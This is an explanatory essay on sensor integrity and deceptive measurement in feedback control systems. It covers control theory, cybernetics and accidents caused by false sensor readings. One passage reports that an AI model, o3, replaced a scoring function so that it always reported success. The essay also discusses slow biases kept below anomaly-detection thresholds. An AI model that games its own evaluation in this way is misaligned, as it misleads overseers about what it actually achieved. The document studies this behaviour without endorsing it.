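# Sensor integrity and deceptive measurement in feedback control systems

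## What does a feedback loop know about the thing it controls?

A feedback control system measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, autopilots and power grids work this way, and so does a person with diabetes who reads a glucose monitor and adjusts an insulin dose. But the system acts on a sensor's reading, which can differ from the actual quantity because a wire picks up interference, a component ages or someone deliberately makes the reading wrong. Sensor integrity is the match between the reading and the actual quantity. Control engineers treat failures of sensor integrity as a fault diagnosis problem and, over the past two decades, have treated them as a security problem too. Artificial intelligence researchers now face another version of the problem, in which a system alters the measurement people use to judge it.

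A heated room contains every part of a feedback loop. The room is the plant, meaning the physical system being controlled. A thermometer is the sensor, and a panel on the wall displays its reading. The heater is the actuator, the controller is the circuit that sets how hard the heater runs, and the set point is the temperature on the dial, here 20 degrees Celsius. A heater on a timer would need no thermometer. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this open-loop control, in which the command depends only on the set point, so nothing corrects for a draught. Feeding the reading back to the controller closes the loop and corrects for the draught, but it also lets errors in the reading affect how hard the heater runs.

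### Why a good loop follows a bad sensor

The textbook chapter *Controller Design* keeps apart two signals that everyday speech merges: the real process variable $x$, and the sensor signal $y$, which is all the controller receives. Write $n$ for the sensor's error, so that $y = x + n$. Let $P$ stand for the plant (heater included) and $C$ for the controller. Both are transfer functions, which give the ratio of output to input at each frequency. Once the room has settled they are plain numbers, and their product $PC$, the loop gain, is the number of degrees by which the heating eventually warms the room for each degree of error on the panel. Let $d$ be the disturbance, expressed as the change in temperature it would cause if nothing reacted to it. With $y_{sp}$ for the set point,

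$$x = PC\,(y_{sp} - y) + d = PC\,(y_{sp} - x - n) + d.$$

Collecting the terms in $x$ and dividing by $1 + PC$ gives

$$x = S\,d + T\,(y_{sp} - n), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+PC}, \quad T = \frac{PC}{1+PC}, \quad S + T = 1.$$

Engineers call $S$ the sensitivity function and $T$ the complementary sensitivity function. The sensor error is in the same bracket as the set point, so a thermometer that reads three degrees low has exactly the same effect on the room as turning the dial up three degrees. No choice of $C$ in this loop can make the room follow the dial without also following the thermometer's error.

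Adding $n$ to both sides gives the panel reading, $y = S\,d + T\,y_{sp} + S\,n$. The loop therefore splits the sensor's error in two. A share $T$ goes into the room with its sign reversed, and a share $S$ stays visible on the panel. The numbers below are for a cold spell that would cool the room by 10 degrees and, separately, for a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low.

| Loop gain $PC$ | $S$ | $T$ | Room's shift from the cold spell | Room's shift from the bad thermometer | Panel's shift from the bad thermometer |
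|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.1 | +2.97 | −0.03 |
| Integral action, settled | 0 | 1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

As the gain increases down the rows, the controller regulates temperature better, but this also shifts more of the thermometer's error into the room's actual temperature and leaves less of it visible on the panel. The room and the panel still differ by three degrees in every row.

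*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists making good systems from bad components among the good properties of feedback, and feeding measurement noise into the system among the bad ones. Both follow from $S$ and $T$. A small relative change in the plant alters the closed-loop response by only $S$ times as much, so at a loop gain of 9, a heater that loses 10 per cent of its power changes the response by about 1 per cent. Feedback does not reduce the effect of sensor errors in this way.

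The table's last row involves integral action, in which a controller accumulates the error over time and adds the running total to its command. Åström shows that if a stable loop with integral action comes to rest, the error must be zero, because any remaining error would keep the integral growing and the command changing. This holds for nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. However, the error in this proof is the one the controller computes, which is the set point minus the reading.

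Let the thermometer slip three degrees low, then, in a room that stands at 20. The panel drops to 17. The controller computes an error of three degrees, and the heater's output climbs. The room warms, with the reading following three degrees behind, and the climb stops when the panel shows 20. By then the room is at 23, and it stays there as long as the heater has the power to hold it. (An undersized heater would be a piece of luck: it would run flat out with the panel stuck below 20, and somebody might wonder why.)

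Integral action is the simplest case of the internal model principle, which *Physical AI* credits to Francis and Wonham in 1976. To cancel a disturbance exactly, and to keep doing so when the plant changes slightly, the feedback path must contain a model that can generate that kind of signal. An integrator can generate a constant, so it fully cancels the effect of a constant draught on the room's temperature. For the same reason, a constant sensor error shifts the room's temperature by the full amount of the error.

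Designers have long known about the conflict between $S$ and $T$. In lecture notes on feedback design, Chen shows that following the set point requires a loop gain far above 1, while suppressing sensor noise requires one far below 1. The standard solution, which Lanari describes in *Performance*, is to make the loop gain depend on frequency. Set points and disturbances mostly change slowly, while measurement noise, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, tends to occur at higher frequencies, so the designer makes the gain large for slow signals and small for fast ones. This works well against jitter but does nothing against a steady bias or a slow drift, because those errors lie in the band where the designer has made $T$ close to 1.

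Chahine and colleagues, who study sensor bias in heating and air-conditioning systems, describe how the feedback loop drives the biased sensor's reading back to its set point, so a monitor watching for out-of-range readings finds nothing. The error appears instead as a mismatch among sensors that normally move together. It can also appear in the heater's command. If a sensor reads 20 degrees when the room is at 23, the heater has to supply more heat than holding 20 would take. To use this to detect the error, an engineer needs a model of the plant that predicts how much heat 20 degrees should take.

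### The state-space model

Most of the theory of faulty and falsified sensors uses one pair of equations:

$$x[k+1] = A\,x[k] + B\,u[k] + w[k]$$

$$y[k] = C\,x[k] + v[k] + a[k]$$

The index $k$ counts time steps, and $x$ is now the whole state, the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant will do. For the room it might hold the temperature of the air and the temperature of the walls. The commands are $u$. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ how the commands enter, and $C$ (now a matrix, no longer the controller) which combinations of the state the sensors measure. The plant's random disturbances are $w$, and the sensors' random noise is $v$. The false part of the measurement is $a$, which is zero for a sensor that works properly. The single error $n$ used above is $v + a$. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*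 (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies $a$ by a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which sensor channels an adversary can reach, and adds a matching term for falsified commands.

A plant is observable if the measurements suffice to work out its state, which depends only on $A$ and $C$. According to Friedland's *Controllability and Observability*, Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea in the mid-1950s to explain why a controller that cancels a plant's instability on paper must fail in practice. In an example from Åström, the output follows a change of set point smoothly, but any load disturbance makes it grow without limit. The test for observability is to stack the matrices $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$, up to $CA^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the state, and check that the stack has rank $n$. The two-temperature room with a thermometer only in the air passes this test if the entry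 of $A$ that describes how the walls warm the air is not zero. The temperature of the walls can then be worked out from the air's readings over time.

A biased thermometer can go through the same test if the bias joins the state as one more unknown. Take a room with a single temperature $\theta$ that keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its warmth from one step to the next, an unmeasured steady heat gain $g$ (sunshine, or a neighbour's heating) and a constant thermometer bias $b$:

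$$\theta[k+1] = \alpha\,\theta[k] + u[k] + g, \qquad y[k] = \theta[k] + b.$$

With three unknowns, $\theta$, $g$ and $b$, the stacked matrix has determinant zero, and the plant is not observable. For example, if the room is three degrees warmer, the thermometer reads three degrees lower and the heat gain is larger by $3(1-\alpha)$, every reading is the same as before. If somebody measures $g$ separately, two unknowns remain, the determinant is $1-\alpha$, and the bias can be calculated from the readings. So a single thermometer's readings can reveal its bias, but only to someone who knows the room's heat balance from another source. An attacker can deliberately look for combinations of changes that the readings don't reveal, and there are false signals that no monitor can detect.

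The usual tool for recovering the state is the filter from Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. It keeps a running estimate $\hat{x}$. At each step it uses the model and the known command to predict where the state will go next, then shifts the prediction by some fraction of the gap between what the sensors reported and what the estimate implied they would report:

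$$\hat{x}[k+1] = A\,\hat{x}[k] + B\,u[k] + K\,r[k], \qquad r[k] = y[k] - C\,\hat{x}[k].$$

That gap, $r$, is the residual. The gain $K$ comes from the assumed sizes of the two noises. When the sensor is noisy and the model is good, $K$ is small and the estimate relies mostly on the model; when the sensor is good and the model is poor, it relies mostly on the sensor. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that the residual is the natural place to look for trouble because, with Gaussian noise and nothing wrong, it averages zero and has a known spread, so a statistical test can raise an alarm when it deviates from that pattern.

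The calculation of $K$ does not allow for a constant sensor bias, so the filter follows a biased sensor much as the thermostat does. In the one-temperature room, with $\alpha = 0.95$, a filter gain of 0.2 and every heat flow known, a constant bias leaves a fraction $(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha+K)$ of itself in the residual, here one fifth. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the estimate settles 2.4 degrees below the true temperature and the residual settles at −0.6, because the model predicts a warmer reading from that much heating. This is still better than the panel, which showed 20 and no error. But noise or a slightly wrong model can easily hide a residual of 0.6 degrees, and the residual approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, as it does in a plant that loses almost no heat.

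### Where the false part comes from

The equations can represent a wrong measurement but not its cause. But the cause determines which defences work, and five causes matter here.

Noise is the ordinary scatter in $v$. For example, a temperature sensor's output voltage is weak, and mains electricity adds a ripple to it at 50 or 60 hertz. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes how filters in the sensor's circuit block this ripple. Engineers can plan for noise because it averages out, and the Kalman filter is designed mainly to deal with it.

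A fault is a wrong reading that nobody intended. In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told users to stop wearing certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors because they read lower than the wearer's actual glucose. A wearer who trusts such a reading may skip insulin or eat extra carbohydrate, both of which raise actual glucose, just as a thermometer that reads low causes a heating system to overheat a room. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

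An outsider can also choose the sensor's error. Tu and colleagues aimed a 4-watt radio transmitter at an infant incubator from 1.9 metres away. The sensor's amplifier turned the signal into a steady false voltage, and the incubator's controller responded to the false temperature by heating the cabin to 38.5°C in one test and letting it cool to 29°C in another. The effect was the same as changing the incubator's temperature setting, and no temperature alarm sounded.

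Sometimes the person who falsifies a reading is part of the system and benefits from its response. US federal crop insurance pays farmers when less rain falls than usual, so the rain gauge acts as the sensor and the insurance payment as the control action. Two Colorado farmers pleaded guilty over a scheme in 2016 and 2017 whose participants covered rain gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone and cut their wires, so that official records showed less rain than had fallen. The two farmers agreed to pay more than $6.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*.

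The last cause is the controller itself, which can change the measurement instead of the thing being measured. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 had to solve competitive programming problems. The model replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success, submitted a trivial program for each problem and obtained a printed accuracy of 1.0.

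Intent matters because a fault does not adapt to the monitor. An ageing thermometer drifts according to its chemistry and temperature, whether the alarm threshold is one degree or five. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) likewise distinguishes faults, which physical laws govern, from attacks, which people design. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) formalise the difference by writing the false signal as $a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k)$, where $\mathcal{K}$ is the adversary's prior knowledge of the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector, and $\mathcal{I}_k$ is the sensor and command data the adversary has collected up to time $k$. Because $\mathcal{K}$ includes knowledge of the detector, the false signal can depend on the detector meant to catch it.

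The room with the filter shows the consequence. Suppose the alarm sounds when the residual passes one degree, and there is no noise. A thermometer that suddenly starts reading four degrees low sets off the alarm at once, because the estimate has had no time to follow and the residual is the full four degrees. An attacker who knows the threshold introduces the same error slowly. The estimate follows the reading, the residual settles at 0.8 degrees, and the alarm stays silent. A fault might develop just as gradually, but only by chance, and an engineer can estimate from past failures how often that happens. There is no such record for an attacker who introduces the error slowly every time because it works.

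The causes are harder to distinguish using the data than their definitions suggest. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that an adversary can make an attack resemble a common fault. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair, since replacing a thermometer fixes a fault but doesn't stop an attack from a transmitter in the next room. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) reports that faults and attacks can also occur together and mask each other, so separate detectors for each may miss both.

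The framework of Teixeira and colleagues fits tampering by the controller least well. It treats knowledge of the plant, the control algorithm and the detector, as well as access to live data, as resources that an adversary has to acquire. A controller already receives the data and computes the commands, and a capable one may also have a good model of the plant. The framework also places the anomaly detector alongside the controller, which makes sense when the threat comes from the network between controller and plant but is a poor choice when the controller has a reason to change what the detector receives.

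## How did cybernetics treat false and hostile information?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s, and over the next three decades its researchers asked what information any regulator needs, whether it is a thermostat, a gunner or a brain. They wrote a lot about noise, less about enemies, and little about sensors that give false readings. But an earlier paper on telephone amplifiers had already shown that the part of a feedback loop that has to be accurate is the path that measures the output and feeds it back.

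### Black's amplifier and Wiener's elevator

Long-distance telephone signals passed through many amplifiers in a row, and small changes in each one's battery voltage added up to a serious change in the signal. Harold Black, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, found a remedy in 1927, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*. As Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, explains, the designer gives the amplifier far more gain than the line needs, then feeds part of the output back to the input so as to throw the excess away. Write $\mu$ for the amplifier's own gain and $\beta$ for the fraction that the feedback circuit returns (for negative feedback, $\mu\beta$ is a negative number). Leaving noise aside, an input $e$ produces the output

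$$E = \frac{\mu e}{1-\mu\beta} \approx -\frac{e}{\beta} \quad \text{when } |\mu\beta| \gg 1.$$

The amplifier's own gain now has almost no effect on the overall gain. In Black's amplifiers, raising the vacuum tubes' supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed the overall gain by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1 per cent. The same increase would have changed the gain of a conventional amplifier of similar size by about 0.7 decibels, or 8 per cent. A field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, ran seventy of the new amplifiers in series.

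The output still depends on $\beta$. Suppose $\mu\beta = -99$. A 10 per cent loss of gain in the tubes then hardly matters, as with the weakened heater, but if the feedback circuit returns 10 per cent too much, the output falls by 9 per cent. Black says that feedback neither appreciably improves nor degrades stability against changes in $\beta$, and that distortion arising in the feedback circuit reaches the output almost undiminished. His two factors, $1/(1-\mu\beta)$ and $-\mu\beta/(1-\mu\beta)$, are the $S$ and $T$ of the heated room. The design works with a poor amplifier because the feedback circuit can consist of passive parts, which hold their values much better than vacuum tubes do.

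In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener explains feedback with the example of an elevator. The outer door should open because the car is at that floor. If it opens merely because someone ordered the car there, the car may have been delayed, and the passenger may step into an empty shaft. He defines feedback as control based on a machine's actual performance instead of its expected performance, and calls the sensors that report actual performance "tell-tales" or "monitors".

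Wiener's rule is harder to follow than it looks, because a tell-tale can also show what was expected to happen instead of what did. A switch showing that the elevator motor has run long enough to reach the third floor would not detect a slipped cable. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a panel light showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. Even a switch on the third floor itself can stick. In the elevator example, Wiener assumes the tell-tale is correct.

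### Two devils and an anti-aircraft gun

Wiener discusses deception in his book's chapter on disorder. He writes that the scientist plays against disorganisation and needs to know which of two kinds of devil it is. He takes the two kinds from an old theological dispute, in which Augustine held that evil is only the absence of good and the Manichaeans held that it is an independent power. The Augustinian devil may be very hard to uncover, but once uncovered it does not change its policy to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it hides its policy, changes it when we begin to discover it, and bluffs. Wiener adds a point from John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, that a player bluffs partly to win the occasional hand and partly so that opponents can never be certain he is not bluffing.

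In control engineering, the ageing thermometer is an example of what Wiener called Augustinian, and the attacker who keeps his error below the alarm threshold is an example of what he called Manichaean. Wiener also saw that the two call for different standards. A physicist's success depends on his best moments because nature does not exploit his mistakes, but a chess player has an opponent who does, so his worst moments determine his success. A monitor that works 99 days in 100 may be good enough for detecting faults, but an attacker who can find out which day it fails will attack on that day.

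Wiener worried at least as much about seeing deception where there is none as about missing it. A scientist who suspects nature of trickery, he argues, wastes time guarding against tricks that nobody will play. He also admits a case that fits his two devils badly. A germ that medicine seems to have conquered may mutate and appear to have deliberately sent doctors back to the start. The germ intends nothing, but its behaviour changes in response to the defence, and for someone designing a monitor, that response matters more than malice.

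Wiener's own wartime work involved a human enemy. In 1940 he volunteered his services to the head of American war research, and he spent the next few years on a device to help anti-aircraft gunners aim. The historian Peter Galison described the problem to Najafi, in *The Ontology of the Enemy*: a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then. Wiener's machine took the radar track of the last several tens of seconds, worked out the statistics of that pilot's flying, and extrapolated. In Wiener's theory of prediction, the estimate of the position $h$ seconds ahead is a weighted sum of past positions,

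$$\hat{x}(t+h) = \int_0^\infty w(s)\,x(t-s)\,ds,$$

with the weights $w$ that make the mean squared error smallest. Those weights depend only on how strongly the position at one moment correlates with the position at another, and the theory assumes that these correlations stay the same over time.

According to Galison, the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, though officials who saw it found even that uncanny. Data from one pilot predicted another pilot poorly. The method was the same whether an aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds because of a design flaw, a clumsy pilot or a gusty wind.

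Wiener therefore handled a human enemy with mathematics suited to the Augustinian devil. A pilot who weaves to avoid shells is hostile, but his weaving has statistical regularities, and the predictor works as long as he does not change them in response to it. A pilot who knew how the predictor worked could fly a regular pattern for half a minute and then abandon the pattern. Kalman's 1960 filter addresses the same prediction problem and also takes the noise statistics as given, which is one reason it fails to detect a slow, deliberate bias.

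### Ashby's count of disturbances and responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, studied regulation by counting possibilities. He imagined a game in which a disturber picks a row of a table, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. A room gives a small example:

| Disturbance | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell | right | cold | very cold |
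| Mild day | warm | right | cold |
| Hot spell | hot | warm | right |

With all three responses available, the regulator can make every outcome "right". Without cooling, the room is warm at best during a hot spell. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with $r$ responses that faces $d$ disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below $d/r$. A regulator with too few responses therefore fails, regardless of how it chooses among them.

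The law implies that a regulator can vary its response only if its information varies, so a thermometer that gives the same reading on a mild day and in a hot spell in effect removes one of the responses. Ashby's measure counts distinctions regardless of whether they are correct. If someone swaps the labels so that the sensor reports every cold spell as hot and every hot spell as cold, it still distinguishes three conditions and, in the sense of information theory, carries as much information as before. But the regulator now cools the room in a cold spell and heats it in a hot one.

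Ashby also argued that a regulator which acts only on error can never be perfect. Good regulation stops information about the disturbance from reaching the outcome. If a water bath stays at exactly 36 degrees, for example, nobody can tell from its temperature that cold water went in. But a regulator that measures only the outcome can detect the disturbance only through the variations it is meant to remove, so if it removed them all, it would have nothing to act on.

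Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in its brain generates more heat when the blood cools, so it can respond only after the blood's temperature has fallen. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cause of the cooling, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. This is consistent with the proof about integral action, because that proof concerns a loop at rest, and the room still gets colder for a while when the draught starts.

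Sensing the cause of an error works better than waiting for the error only if the sensor is right. If a cow's skin wrongly signaled icy air, the cow would overheat until its blood-temperature sensors corrected the mistake. That is a good reason to keep the slower blood-temperature loop in reserve, as Conant and Ashby say the cow does.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's title makes a much larger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof goes as follows. Let $S$ be the events in the system, $R$ the regulator's actions and $Z$ the outcomes, with each pair of an action and a system event fixing one outcome. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each system event, and the best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes,

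$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

as small as possible. Entropy here measures how widely the outcomes scatter. Now suppose that for some event $s$ the best regulator sometimes takes an action leading to $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best after all. Every action it takes for a given $s$ must therefore lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep one of those actions and drop the others, which leaves a rule assigning a single action to each system event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

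The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex". Their notion of a model is also very weak. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle counts as a function of the hole's position even though it never changes.

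Two further objections bear on false measurements. First, Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that the regulator in the proof responds to $S$ itself, so the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and does not allow for a wrong sensor. Second, low entropy requires only steady outcomes, and Thobani notes that a regulator could achieve it by forcing the outcome to a bad value. The misled thermostat that holds the room at a steady 23 degrees has an outcome entropy of zero, so it is an optimal regulator by Conant and Ashby's criterion.

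Later authors have repaired the theorem in different ways. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives some data and must select what to store before it receives one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough and it stores no more than it needs, its memory must be equivalent to the probability of each system state given the data. This is a proper model, but the probabilities depend on assumptions about how the data arose, which tampering can make false.

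Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them as readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, and even a doorstop counts as a good regulator with a single belief that never changes. In their framework, each belief is a set of states the environment might be in, and a reading that none of those states could produce leaves the updated set empty. This is similar to a residual passing its alarm threshold, and an attacker who knows the model can avoid both by sending only readings that the model allows.

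### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers, an American control theorist, applied the feedback loop to psychology in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. He argued that organisms vary their behaviour to keep a perception close to a reference value, whereas psychologists usually treated behaviour as the output of a stimulus or a plan. A driver in a gusty crosswind constantly moves the steering wheel, while the view of the lane ahead hardly changes. Someone who recorded only the wheel's movements would miss that the driver was keeping that view steady.

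Powers proposed finding out what a system controls by disturbing a variable and watching whether the system cancels the disturbance. Applied to a thermostat, the test shows that it controls the thermometer reading, not the room's temperature. A hand held close to the thermometer raises the reading, so the heater cuts back and the room gets colder until the reading returns to 20°C. A draught could not reveal this, because it cools the room and lowers the reading together, and the thermostat restores both.

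When the perception is false, successful control therefore produces a real error, as in the heated room. A system that can alter its own perception could even remove the error it perceives without changing the world. The delusion box, a thought experiment from AI research, is based on this idea.

Critics dispute how much of behaviour consists of feedback loops, not the algebra, which holds for any such loop. Some movements seem too fast for feedback to guide, and others go on without it. In the late 1970s Polit and Bizzi cut the sensory nerves from monkeys' arms, and the animals could still point at a target with an arm they could neither see nor feel. The theory's best quantitative evidence comes from simple tasks such as keeping a cursor on a mark, but Powers extended it to perceptions as abstract as keeping to a principle. Another objection is that people care about more than their perceptions.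 Parents want their child to be safe, and would not settle for falsely believing it.

### A disturber that writes the report

Of these writers, Wiener came closest to the later theory of sensor attacks. Near the end of his book, he describes communication as one of von Neumann's games, in which a speaker and a listener play against a team trying to jam the message, and each side assumes that the other is using its best policy. But he does not specify the jammers' possible moves, knowledge or limits. Jammers also only have to destroy a message, whereas a sensor attacker replaces the message with a plausible false one. Ashby's disturber is weaker still, since it moves first and the regulator always sees the move.

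Having the variety that Ashby's law requires does not protect a regulator from false reports. In a modified version of Ashby's game, the disturber chooses the weather and also writes the report that the regulator reads. The regulator still has three responses for three disturbances, as the law requires, but the report is now worthless, and each response is right for only one kind of weather. If the regulator follows a fixed rule, a disturber who knows the rule can defeat it every time. The regulator's best policy is to choose at random, which makes it right one time in three. This is von Neumann's reason for bluffing, and it follows from specifying what the adversary can do. When the adversary can do this much, there is little more to work out, so a useful theory has to limit the adversary, for instance to some of the sensors or to errors that stay below an alarm threshold.

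If the regulator can measure the room's true temperature, it can detect the false reports after a few rounds of cooling in cold weather. If the disturber also writes the report of the outcome, the regulator can receive "right" after every round, just as it would with honest reports and perfect control. None of these works gave a method for determining which case applies to a given plant and set of sensors.

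## What has happened when sensors misled automatic systems?

In each accident described here, a fault or a design decision, not an adversary, produced a false reading, and a computer or a crew acted on it. One happened at a nuclear power station. The others happened to airliners and involved the angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the fuselage that turns with the airflow and measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The wing stalls, or loses lift, above a certain angle, so flight computers use this reading to decide when to push the nose down.

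### A lamp that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened, as designed, to release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling system. It then stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the lamp showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so it could not detect a stuck valve. The commission also found that the plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

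In the state-space model, the valve's position is part of the state $x$, but the lamp displayed part of the command $u$. A monitor that predicted the lamp from the command would always have had a residual of zero, whether the valve was open or shut.

A second instrument misled the operators even though it was accurate. The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system was full. But when the valve is open, steam forming elsewhere in the system can push water up into the tank even as the system loses water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling up completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods, and the commission estimated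 that the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Other investigations therefore blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the damage but held that this did not explain the fundamental causes. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the essential fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve behind it. The same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. The pressuriser level rose there as the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9 per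 cent power and somebody closed the second valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants how to respond correctly.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required control rooms to show the actual position of relief and safety valves.

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for checks before its planned return from XL Airways Germany to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation, which they worked on for the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

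According to the BEA findings reproduced in Albright's *Case study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, the two vanes stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were correct when the vanes froze, because the aircraft was holding a steady cruising angle. They became wrong only when the aircraft slowed down and its nose came up. By then the two sensors agreed, and the aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew that they had stuck.

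One item on the list was to check the automatic protections that stop an A320 from stalling. The crew set the engines to idle at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specifies about 14,000 feet for this check, and waited for the protections to act. They never did, because the computers were still receiving cruise angles. The display also showed the aircraft's limit speeds as too low. The BEA found that these speeds had become proportional to the current airspeed, and a simplified equation for level flight shows why. The wing's lift must equal the weight $W$, so

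$$W = k\,V^2\,c(\alpha), \qquad V_{\text{lim}} = V\sqrt{\frac{c(\alpha)}{c(\alpha_{\text{max}})}},$$

where $V$ is the airspeed, $c(\alpha)$ is the lift coefficient at angle of attack $\alpha$, $k$ depends on the air density and the wing area, and $V_{\text{lim}}$ is the speed at which the aircraft would reach its maximum permitted angle. In normal flight, $\alpha$ rises as $V$ falls, and $V_{\text{lim}}$ stays put. If $\alpha$ is frozen, $V_{\text{lim}}$ is a fixed fraction of $V$. Suppose the frozen angle corresponds to a quarter of the maximum lift coefficient. The display then puts the limit at half the current speed, however slowly the aircraft is flying, and the crew can never see themselves reach it.

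The third sensor still worked, and it set off the stall warning at 99 knots. Seven seconds earlier, the aircraft had slowed past 107 knots, the minimum speed it should have been able to hold, but the pilots had not agreed beforehand at what speed to abandon the check. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the protections would normally have prevented this too. When the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose past 50 degrees and he lost control. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people aboard.

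Besides the third sensor, the aircraft had one other piece of evidence against the two frozen ones. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. In the equation above, with $\alpha$ frozen and the flaps fixed, slowing from 200 to 100 knots cuts the first estimate to a quarter of its value, while the second hardly changes. The mismatch triggered a message for the crew to check the weight, but nobody noticed the message.

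The BEA made four recommendations, on non-revenue flights, equipment testing, changes of flight-control mode and stall recovery. The European regulator published a safety bulletin on check flights two years after the accident. Sensors frozen at matching angles remained a risk. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a later incident in which the flight-control system had already rejected the third air-data unit when the crew switched off the second. Airbus then warned operators that if two or three vanes froze at the same angle, an increase in Mach number (speed relative to that of sound) could activate the stall protection unnecessarily. In the 2008 accident, frozen vanes had instead kept the protection off when the aircraft needed it. The US regulator, the FAA, later ordered airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family.

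### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas flight 72 had two good sensors and one bad one, which is the situation triple redundancy is meant to handle. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values for every quantity it measured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit's processor was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The unit could therefore send the value of some other quantity labelled as the angle of attack and marked as valid.

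The flight computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and, when these were consistent, used the average of the first two. If either of those two deviated significantly from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds instead. A single spike was over by the end of that period, so it did no harm. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live data, it could enter the calculation. The computers then responded to a stall that was not happening.

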